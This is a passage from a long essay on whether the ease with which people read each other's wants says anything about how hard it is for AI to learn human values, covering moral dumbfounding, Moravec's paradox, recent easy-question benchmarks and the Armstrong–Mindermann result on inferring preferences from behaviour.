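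The study became famous even though it had only 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, challenged it by offering people possible reasons based on harm or social norms. People readily endorsed them, and once the researchers excluded everyone who did, dumbfounding effectively disappeared. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also argue that reasons lie behind these verdicts. People may not believe the story is harmless, even when the interviewer tells them it is.

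McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Just wrong?* that a replication of the original interviews found dumbfounding again. They also found that Royzman's exclusion criteria wrongly removed about half of the people they should have kept. With stricter criteria, which wrongly removed fewer than 10%, some people still had no reason to give. Dumbfounding seems to be real but rarer than its fame suggests.

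Maier's experiment is also a reason for caution about endorsements. Once his participants had seen the twirling weight, they credited it with helping them, although it had no effect. Someone who agrees with a researcher's suggestion that incest is harmful may be recognising the reason she had all along or accepting a plausible one she has just heard.

The dispute matters here because a verdict that follows from a short principle, such as "don't risk harming your family", might have a short description even if the person struggles to state the principle. McHugh and colleagues favour a different account, in which people learn to sort actions into right and wrong through repetition, as they learn other categories. If Sam passes on something that Alex told him in confidence, you change the subject and tell Sam fewer secrets, without saying to yourself that he did wrong. On their account, after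 enough of these occasions, which could take years, the sorting becomes automatic and a judgement takes an instant. People rarely discuss taboos, so they practise the verdict on incest without practising any reasons for it.

### Why good and bad seem easy to teach

An argument on Arbital applies this to value. The brain works out how good an outcome is and makes the answer available as one fairly simple quantity, so goodness feels like a plain property of the outcome. But the boundary between good and bad, the argument goes, is far more "wiggly" than the boundary between red and blue, and would take far more examples to trace. Because goodness feels simple, it seems that we could just tell an AI to produce the good kind of happiness and not the bad kind, such as a universe tiled with tiny agents feeling the simplest possible pleasure, and that a few examples would be enough if it didn't understand,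 as they would be for colors.

Colour is a good test of this because judging it feels just as simple. You see that a tomato is red, and you picture the candidate arriving for a cancelled interview and see that they have been treated shabbily. For a patch of light on a screen, red really is a simple category. A computer stores the patch as three numbers, and it could learn roughly where red begins and ends from a few dozen labelled patches.

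Working out the colour of an object is harder than working out the colour of a patch of light, because the light that reaches your eye depends on the lighting as well as the object. A sheet of white paper at dusk sends less light to your eye than a lump of coal at noon, but the paper looks white and the coal looks black. You feel no extra effort in seeing this. If the harder problem feels as simple as the easier one, we can't use that feeling to tell whether goodness has a simple boundary or a complicated one.

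We have to look at cases to find out how complicated the boundary of "considerate" is, because a feeling is much weaker evidence. Deleting an interview from the calendar is considerate if the candidate asked to postpone it, careless if nobody told her, and cruel if the point was to humiliate her. The action is the same each time, but the judgment depends on what several people know, want and have promised, whereas a tomato's redness does not.

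Introspection doesn't settle how many examples a machine would need, because that depends partly on the machine's prior. For example, a new assistant who has worked in other offices might need only two or three corrections to learn which meetings her boss is willing to move.

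## Whether tasks that feel easy are hard for machines

Some AI researchers think that when a task feels easy to people, that is a sign it will be hard for a machine, because engineers have had the most trouble building the abilities that people use without effort. If they are right, the ease of reading a colleague's intentions is a reason to expect that ability to be hard to build into a machine.

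### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known version of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. Moravec had worked for years on robots that find their own way around, and in an earlier essay, *Robots That Rove*, he complained that their programs are harder to get right than most, because a roaming robot will sooner or later meet a combination of circumstances that wrecks the programmer's plan.

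In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated how computers compared with people at arithmetic and at seeing. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, of which only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec judged that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. For seeing, he compared computers with the human retina, then scaled up to the whole brain. He estimated that matching it would take ten trillion calculations a second, or about ten thousand of the Cray supercomputers of the day.

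His explanation is evolutionary. He wrote that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and moving contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had about ten thousand times as long to refine the older abilities. People are therefore superb at seeing and walking but clumsy at logic. On his account, logic seems especially difficult only because we are bad at it.

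An ability's age can't be the whole explanation, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that an ability must have been valuable enough for selection to keep improving it. Good eyesight helps an animal however well others of its species see, but being good at communicating is little use when the rest of the species is bad at it. He also admits that extra time would make no difference if evolution had found the best possible design early.

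Erdil has a different account of why the old abilities look easy. He thinks we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outperform the typical person. Nearly everyone can cross a crowded room without bumping into anyone, while a chess master reliably beats an ordinary player, so chess looks harder.

This theory does not clearly predict whether reading intentions will be hard for machines. Animals that live in groups have presumably benefited from predicting one another for a very long time, which would make the ability hard to reproduce. But Erdil also expects machines to master a task sooner when they can train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and people have written an enormous amount about what other people want. Moravec's own claim was about perception and mobility, so applying it to folk psychology or morality requires a further argument.

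### Forecasts that went wrong in each direction

The standard example of the mistake Moravec had in mind is the Summer Vision Project at MIT. In July 1966, Seymour Papert wrote a plan for a group of summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The final goal was a program that could name the objects in a picture by matching them against a list of known ones. The plan was far too optimistic, though more modest than the story people often tell, in which a professor asks one student to solve vision over the summer. According to Erdil, programs could not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

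In 2016, half a century after Papert's memo, the AI researcher Andrew Ng offered a contrary rule of thumb in the *Harvard Business Review*: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. This is close to the argument from ease, but Ng was advising managers about what to automate and did not discuss values.

Ng and Moravec each described what they had seen, but between their observations engineers had mostly stopped writing rules for vision by hand and started training networks on labelled examples. That change may even have made it an advantage for a task to feel easy, because someone who can recognise a cat in under a second can label thousands of photographs in a day. A task that takes an expert a week of thought yields very few examples for the same money.

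How hard an ability is for a machine therefore depends on the methods available at the time. Papert's group and Ng described much the same ability, which went from nearly impossible to routine for machines while its difficulty for people stayed the same.

### Narayanan's criticism

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he observes that nobody has tested it, although many researchers repeat it as fact. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. The difficulty is deciding which tasks to include. He argues that when researchers say the paradox holds up, they are thinking only of tasks that people in their field find interesting.

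The table sorts tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines. Most of the examples are Narayanan's.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses. *Programmers solve these daily and nobody remarks on it.* | Playing soccer. *Researchers find these fascinating, because people prove that the task is possible.* |
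| **Hard for people** | Searching the web; multiplying ten-digit numbers. *Companies invest heavily, because the help is so valuable.* | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts. *Little progress, so little discussion.* |

People and machines differ on the tasks in the top right and bottom left cells, so anyone who looks only at those two cells will see a strong pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, with 250 in each cell, so that a task's difficulty for people has no connection with its difficulty for machines. Suppose also that researchers discuss 100 tasks from each of the two interesting cells and 10 from each of the other two. Someone who follows their discussions will hear of 110 tasks that are easy for people, of which 100, or 91%, are hard for machines. Among all 1,000 tasks, 50% of those that are easy for people are hard for machines.

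A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes the same argument but treats the paradox as a useful observation that needs rewording. Its examples of tasks that are hard for both humans and machines include protein folding, but computers now predict the shapes of most proteins well. Because the difficulty of a task for machines can change, even a fair sample of tasks would need to state when it was taken.

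The selection effect undermines the usual evidence for the paradox but doesn't show that the paradox is false, since a fair sample might still contain a weaker version of the pattern. There is also no neutral way to count tasks, so the question has no answer until someone specifies which tasks they care about. If judging the brightness of an image is one task, judging the brightness of its left half could be another, and a critic could keep adding such tasks to the top left cell indefinitely.

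Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy for computers, he was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs do well in small closed worlds with fixed rules but break down in real situations. Reasoning about real situations takes common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. Narayanan concludes that reasoning in general was never easy for AI, and that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities that reasoning depends on.

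His point about closed worlds is good, but his claim that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved" has held up less well. By November, researchers at Google DeepMind were describing breakthrough-level performance in mathematics, programming and science. Mathematics fits his suggestion that machines improve fastest where something can check their answers immediately, as a proof checker can.

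Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has misled people into generalising from AI's success at chess to running a government, and into believing that robots will stay clumsy for a long time. Computer vision was a favourite example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book in 1988, but hardly anyone could have told from the difficulty of vision at the time that a breakthrough was possible.

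Narayanan would rather not forecast capabilities at all. New technologies spread slowly (electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories), so he thinks societies have time to adapt to what already exists. This advice works better for jobs than for the failures that worry Carlsmith, because developers may not get a second attempt after one of those.

### Easy questions in 2026

The most prominent recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that are easy for people and need no special knowledge. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published it on 24 November 2026. In one question, the test-taker sees some coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only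 by answering all four correctly on each of four attempts.

On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They passed an average of 86% of the families. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get sixteen answers right in a row only about 61% of the time, so the models' mistakes must be concentrated in certain families.

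Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. These include misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Misreading the image was also the most common error in *StateSight* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles on which researchers asked models to show their working.

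Kelly and colleagues note that AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest and contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics. These results look like a clear case of Moravec's paradox. They also fit Erdil's December 2024 forecast that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers and surgeons.

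But the researchers chose the questions partly because machines fail them. They collected popular social media posts about silly AI mistakes, then wrote new questions. They kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to build a test of reliability, but it deliberately introduces the selection effect in Narayanan's table, so the result doesn't measure what share of easy questions machines get wrong.

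The best models may be no worse than people at these questions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three out of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The raters answered only the seed questions, so their average is only roughly comparable to the models' 96% to 98%, and it doesn't show how often a person would get all sixteen answers in a family right.

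*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the paradox because it describes no step that removed questions for being too easy for machines. Its 522 questions are about things people infer from a picture or a short video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Reviewers removed questions that needed expertise or had more than one reasonable answer, and 15% of the original 3,466 remained. People answered 93.1% correctly, compared with 53.6% for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. Most of the 25 models scored below 40%, usually doing worst on the social questions.

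Letting models crop and zoom in on the images helped, but the best combination of model and tools still scored only 59.3% on a subset of the questions. Faulty logic explained 5% of the failures. The models had mostly misjudged what the images showed or missed something the scene implied.

The way the questions were chosen may exaggerate the gap between people and machines. Reviewers rejected any question that a close-up of the right spot would answer, and machines may do best on those. The human score is also high partly because every question needed the reviewers' unanimous agreement. In addition, accuracy is only a proxy for how easy a task feels. The annotators were unsure about 63 of the questions and still got 85.7% of those right, so people can be good at a judgement that doesn't feel certain.

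The two tests came out within two months of each other, and both have questions that ordinary people answer well. The best models got about 97% on one and 54% on the other. No one could have predicted which result to expect just from knowing that the questions are easy for people.

### How much felt ease should change a forecast

Suppose someone has to guess whether an ability is cheap or costly for machines and knows only that it feels easy. The answer depends on two rates: how often cheap abilities feel easy, and how often costly ones do. Bayes' rule combines them with the odds the person started with:

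odds that it is cheap, given felt ease = starting odds × (share of cheap abilities that feel easy ÷ share of costly abilities that feel easy)

Suppose 100 abilities take little computation and 100 take a lot, and people say that 60 of the first group and 50 of the second feel easy. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real rates. In this example, 110 abilities feel easy, and 60 of those take little computation. Learning that an ability feels easy therefore raises the probability that it takes little computation from 50% to about 55%. Ease would be evidence that an ability takes little computation, but so weak that the argument from ease would hardly be worth making.

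Now suppose Moravec was right, and 30% of the abilities that are easy for machines feel easy to us, compared with 70% of those that are hard for machines. With 100 abilities of each kind, 100 feel easy, and only 30 of those are easy for machines. Feeling easy therefore lowers the probability that an ability is easy for machines from 50% to 30%. But someone who had good independent reasons to be 80% confident that an ability was easy for machines should still be about 63% confident after learning that it feels easy.

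If abilities that need a lot of processing feel easy at the same rate as abilities that need little, then knowing that an ability feels easy doesn't change the probability that it needs a lot, however high that rate is. For example, if 90% of each kind feel easy, a probability of 50% stays at 50%. Evidence about introspection shows that a great deal of processing can go on without any feeling of effort. At most, this suggests that many abilities that need a lot of processing feel easy, but we would also have to know how many of the others do.

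"Felt ease is uninformative" and "felt ease signals difficulty" are therefore different claims. To support the first, a researcher would have to show that abilities that are hard for machines feel easy to people about as often as abilities that are easy for machines. To support the second, she would have to show that the hard ones feel easy more often. Both claims require her to choose the abilities without looking at how machines perform, and to include some that people find hard, which neither of the 2026 tests does. If she used only the tasks that researchers talk about in the 1,000-task example, she would find that 9% of the tasks that are easy for machines feel easy to people, compared with 91% of those that are hard for machines. She would then conclude that a task that feels easy has a 9% chance of being easy for machines, when the correct figure in that example is 50%.

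The argument that alignment will be easy because understanding people feels easy fails if felt ease tells us very little about how hard a task is for machines. To argue instead that alignment must be hard because understanding people feels so easy, one would have to show that tasks that feel easy tend to be hard for machines, and the evidence for that is still thin.

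## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Maya eats a slice of cake when she is hungry and another when she is full. Most people who know her could say whether she enjoyed the second slice or gave in to it, without feeling that they had worked anything out. A machine with only a record of what she ate would find this harder, because several very different sets of wants could have led her to eat the same two slices.

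### Inferring wants from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function that would explain what someone does. Engineers like the method because it is hard to write down a score for scrambling an egg well but easy to film a cook. A program could copy the cook instead, but then it would never scramble eggs better than she does, and it might fail in a kitchen with an unfamiliar stove.

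*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have long used a method much like inverse reinforcement learning, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Both fields assume that people choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward, given their beliefs. This assumption lets researchers predict behaviour in conditions that haven't been observed. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there was little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danes' preferences about cars and used them to calculate how people would behave under taxes the country had never tried.

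Machines can learn some wants from behaviour well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

Researchers usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best. If β is 1 and someone watches a thriller on 73% of evenings and a comedy on 27%, the thriller's reward must be higher by ln(73/27), or about 1.

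This works badly when the mistakes aren't random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If she smokes on 99 days out of 100, the formula scores smoking about 4.6 higher than not smoking. It also predicts very accurately whether she will smoke the next day, so the researcher couldn't detect the error from the data.

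Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless, because adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all leaves the same option best. Other uncertainty goes away with more varied observations. A commuter who always takes the bus may like buses or may have no car, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that a learned reward can end up reflecting constraints and beliefs missing from the data. Watching the commuter during a week with a borrowed car would help show which explanation is right.

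### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an uncertainty that more observation can't remove. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what she wants. The *planner*, p, is the procedure that turns those wants into a policy, and it includes all her skills and biases. Her policy, π, is the result:

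p(R) = π

The machine can observe π and has to work out R from it. This is a bit like having to name the first of two numbers when told only that they add up to ten. Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the machine already has a complete description of π, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. The theorem implies that if we assume nothing about how well Maya plans, her behaviour is compatible with any account of what she wants.

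Suppose leaving the cake always scores 0 for Maya, and eating it scores between −1 and 1. *Regret* here means how far she falls short of the best score she could have had. The table shows her total regret over the two slices and what a helper would do if it believed each explanation.

| Explanation | Reward for eating when hungry | Reward for eating when full | Maya's regret | What a helper would do |
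|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake always | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bring cake both times |
| Hates cake and plans backwards | −1 | −1 | 2 | Keep cake away both times |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Wants to stop when full but fails | 1 | −1 | 1 | Bring cake when she is hungry, remove it when she is full |
| Wants cake only when full, and fails to resist it when hungry | −1 | 1 | 1 | Remove cake when she is hungry, bring it when she is full |

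Every explanation predicts that Maya eats both slices, and each would predict her behaviour perfectly for the rest of her life, but the helpers do very different things.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three explanations *degenerate*, and all three fit any behaviour. In one, whatever the person does earns a point, and she picks the highest score. In another, whatever she does loses a point, and she picks the lowest score. In the third, nothing earns points, and she acts as she does anyway. None of them can describe an ordinary lapse, such as eating too much after dinner, because under them everything she does is perfect, perfectly wrong or pointless.

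Even a cautious compromise can leave a helper with high regret if it doesn't know which explanation is right. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow this result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for a related problem. In Maya's case the worst possible regret is 2, assuming she eats whatever the helper brings. A helper that always brings cake has a regret of 2 if she hates it. One that tosses a coin each time has an expected regret of 1 whether she always likes cake or always hates it, and no strategy can guarantee less.

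### Why simplicity does not settle it

"Hates cake and plans backwards" sounds like a contrived explanation of Maya's behaviour. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule can't be relied on to eliminate such explanations.

Like Yudkowsky, they measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The argument goes as follows:

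1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that together produce the person's policy, and suppose that they need a program of a million bits.
2. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions.
3. Each degenerate explanation needs only a few instructions beyond the policy, such as "do this whatever the reward is".
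4. If all these extra instructions come to 200 bits, each degenerate explanation takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and so is almost as simple as the simplest explanation there is.

A similar argument applies to reversing someone's wants. If we negate every reward and have the planner flip the signs back before using them, the behaviour stays the same. So (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and it is about as simple. The last explanation in the table comes from reversing the one above it in this way.

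Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for "reasonable" programming languages, in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a perverse language in which the correct account of Maya takes two characters and every other account takes pages, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages. The results also hold under some other definitions of simplicity. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, for instance, "wants nothing" still counts as simple, because a planner that ignores the reward function runs about as fast as the policy.

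Two explanations can be "about as simple" as each other and still differ greatly in probability. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation that is ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. The proof allows a gap of that size between Maya's real wants and their reverse, but it doesn't show which would be shorter. A difference of a few bits that depends on the choice of programming language is also poor evidence that someone likes cake.

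The remaining step is that the reasonable explanation, meaning one that people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and failings, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this. They label it a conjecture, describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative, and give three reasons:

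- A reasonable account has to contain a great deal of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Any particular account therefore contains choices that the behaviour itself doesn't dictate.
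- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of getting from behaviour to wants for a very long time without finding one.

These are good reasons to think that the reasonable account is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than Maya's behaviour, which is complex too. Her behaviour comes from her brain, and she presumably wants some things and fails to get others, so the shortest program for her behaviour might work by describing those wants and failures. In that case the degenerate explanations would contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. Similarly, the laws of physics are complicated, but physicists still expect them to be part of the simplest explanation of what happens in the world.

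Armstrong restates the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does. That would follow if no short program could calculate her biases from her behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence that none exists. Even if one existed, the account that reverses her wants would still be about as simple as the right one.

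Armstrong and Mindermann also appeal to Moravec's paradox, and compare judging someone's irrationality to social skills, which seem simple to us but are very complex to define. This comparison adds little evidence, since the paradox itself is poorly tested, but it does suggest why many people find the theorem hard to believe. If Maya's friends can see at a glance that she is giving in to temptation, it's natural to suppose that the temptation is visible in what she does.

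### A complete record still needs a theory of mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, we have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The real problem is harder because computers are limited and we see only a little of what people do, but Christiano considers even the easy version wide open.

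The difficulty comes from wanting an AI to do better than the person. If we only wanted the AI to imitate Maya, a more accurate model of her would always be better, and an AI that imitated her perfectly would eat both slices. To help her, the AI has to know which parts of her behaviour to preserve and which to correct. A model of her mistakes provides this information, which is why Christiano writes that it "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". We can't use accuracy to check whether we have the right model of her mistakes, because every row of the table is perfectly accurate.

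Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing everything they do. He also thinks that if we asked in some principled way what the human brain optimises, the most likely answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean when they talk about what they want.

He accepts that the approach works in narrow domains, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. Navigation is an example, because few drivers are tempted to take a slow route they will later regret. This fits the success of Google Maps. Designing a city or running a company is different, because the consequences spread widely and the people in charge make many kinds of mistakes.

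A researcher can do better by building particular mistakes into the model. Evans and colleagues did this with temptation by assuming that a person divides the value of a reward by (1 + delay). If the delay is measured in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth about 3.4, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

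One study simulated a walker who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. In one test, the walker ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Under a model that allowed only for random mistakes, the walker appeared to prefer doughnuts. A model that included temptation gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. When 120 people rated explanations for similar walks, they also gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

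The researchers built in the assumption that people can be tempted. They didn't include walkers who hate the café and plan backwards, so the program never had to rule out that possibility. It could infer that Maya wants to stop when she is full because the researchers had already done the part of the work that Christiano considers most important.

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no such model will be exactly right, because a complete account of how wants lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred wants. Skalse and Abate describe experiments in which wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that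 a wrong assumption about which options someone had can be catastrophic. For example, if Maya never saw the fruit bowl, we can't infer from her choice of cake whether she prefers it to fruit.

People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. A viewer might try several kinds of film before settling on thrillers, for example. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person and compares two assumptions about them.

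Suppose first that the viewer's choices improve until they are, on average, almost as good as the best available. An observer can then do well at identifying the best option by guessing the viewer's last choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much better that option is than the others. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies, or may find comedies unbearable.

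Suppose instead that the viewer learns what she likes but remains noisily rational, so she still chooses a comedy now and then, and does so more often the closer she rates the two options. The researchers prove that an observer can use these slips to estimate the size of the difference increasingly well. The observer can therefore learn something under this assumption about mistakes that is impossible to learn under the other. Both assumptions imply that the viewer tends to choose what is good for her, which is false under "hates cake and plans backwards".

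### How people manage it

People infer each other's wants all day, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as much as to machines. If behaviour isn't enough to reveal wants, people must be adding something to what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a want or a mistake that no observation of behaviour could supply. One example is that people seldom try to get what they hate.

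In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from evolution, which gave people similar "empathy modules" and reused them for self-assessment. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, nearly everyone will agree that the person is angry, probably including the person. Maya's friends agree with each other about the second slice because their modules are alike, and Maya agrees with them because she applies much the same module to herself.

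On this account, her agreement isn't independent proof that her friends are right. Their success at predicting her isn't either, because the mechanisms for predicting people evolved together with those for reading their wants, and the hypothesis that she always likes cake would predict her eating equally well. Armstrong still proposes to adopt her friends' way of judging as an explicit normative assumption, so that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality counts as evidence of what those are.

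People already have the assumptions needed to infer wants from behaviour, and they don't notice using them. This would explain why the inference can feel easy even though it is impossible from behaviour alone. Some of these assumptions may be present very early, since infants have expectations about what agents will do.

Armstrong warns that the modules work in typical situations and may fail in others. He gives the example of programmers who train a system to detect clickbait by collecting headlines that seem to them to be clickbait and adjusting the system until its answers look right. They are putting their own judgement of what readers really want into the system, though they may think of this as debugging. He thinks this is fine where people's judgements agree, but expects the results to carry over poorly to new situations and sometimes to other people. He worries most about a powerful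 AI that could change the world in ways that no one's intuitions have prepared them for.

An experiment on snacks offers a partial test. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) asked 31 hungry people to learn which of two snacks a partner had chosen, for 20 different pairs. Participants had already shown which snacks they preferred themselves. They saw each pair 30 times, and the feedback after each answer was correct 80% of the time.

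Participants made more mistakes when the partner's preferences differed from their own. The gap was largest at the start, which is consistent with participants first assuming that the partner was like them. But it remained in the last ten showings of each pair, when participants were no longer improving. They also answered faster when the answer matched their own tastes.

Using oneself as a model was still a good strategy. In simulations based on the participants' real preferences, the best learner that started from its own tastes beat a neutral one by 7.2 percentage points on the first showing, when there was no other evidence. In simulations with random preferences, where one person's tastes were unrelated to another's, learners influenced by their own tastes did worse than neutral ones. This supports Armstrong's warning in a small way, since assuming that other people are like us makes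 our predictions worse when they aren't.

The experiment is weaker support for a special module. The researchers repeated it with 30 people who thought they were learning correct answers and didn't know another person was involved. Their own preferences influenced them in much the same way. The only clear sign of thinking about another mind was that people who knew they had a partner did better on the first showing, apparently because they considered which snacks are popular. 90% of participants valued a Twix above Polo Fruits, and someone with unusual tastes might still know that.

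More importantly, participants never had to distinguish what the partner wanted from what the partner chose by mistake, because the right answer was whatever the partner had picked. The experiment therefore shows that people make assumptions about what others want, but it doesn't test whether they share assumptions about how others make mistakes. According to the theorem, assumptions about mistakes are at least as important.

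### Evidence beyond behaviour

The theorem applies to a machine whose only evidence is what a person would do, so one reply is to give it other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss looking inside the person's head. They imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action.

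If we could see the procedure Alice used, we could check whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented each of the cards, Bob and winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting the symbols in a brain is itself an old and difficult problem.

Asking Maya what she wants does not automatically get around the theorem, because talking is also behaviour, and a complete policy includes everything a person would say. If she says "I wish I'd stopped after dinner", someone defending "likes cake always" can add that she also likes saying such things. But if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they regret, her remark rules out "likes cake always" and fits "wants to stop when full but fails" very well.

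The assumption that people's remarks show what they want needs exceptions. Someone who thanks an aunt for a jumper they dislike isn't reporting a preference, and a dinner guest may politely claim to regret a third helping. People know roughly when to discount such remarks, but a full list of exceptions would be long and would require writing down much of folk psychology.

Perhaps nobody has to write down the normative assumptions. People have produced a vast amount of text, including diaries, novels, advice columns and textbooks on cognitive bias, that describes what they wanted, what they did instead and which of the two they call the mistake. A machine that has learned from this text may have learned the normative assumptions too. Armstrong himself suggests something close to this in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. If an AI already understands human concepts, it might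 be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat that as roughly true.

This seems to be the best reply to any pessimist who uses the theorem to argue that value learning must be difficult. The theorem shows that a machine needs some assumptions beyond the behaviour it observes, but not that those assumptions are hard to supply. A system trained on human writing has much more to go on than one that has only a log of Maya's meals. Someone still has to decide that the system should trust the text, and whose accounts it should trust where people disagree. The writing will also be least helpful about situations that no one has yet experienced, which is where Armstrong expects people's own judgement to fail.

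de Font-Reaulx is more hopeful about new situations, because he thinks that values are connected in ways that make them predictable. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin surely cares about, such as his health. A machine could do the same if it represented why people want things as well as what they want.

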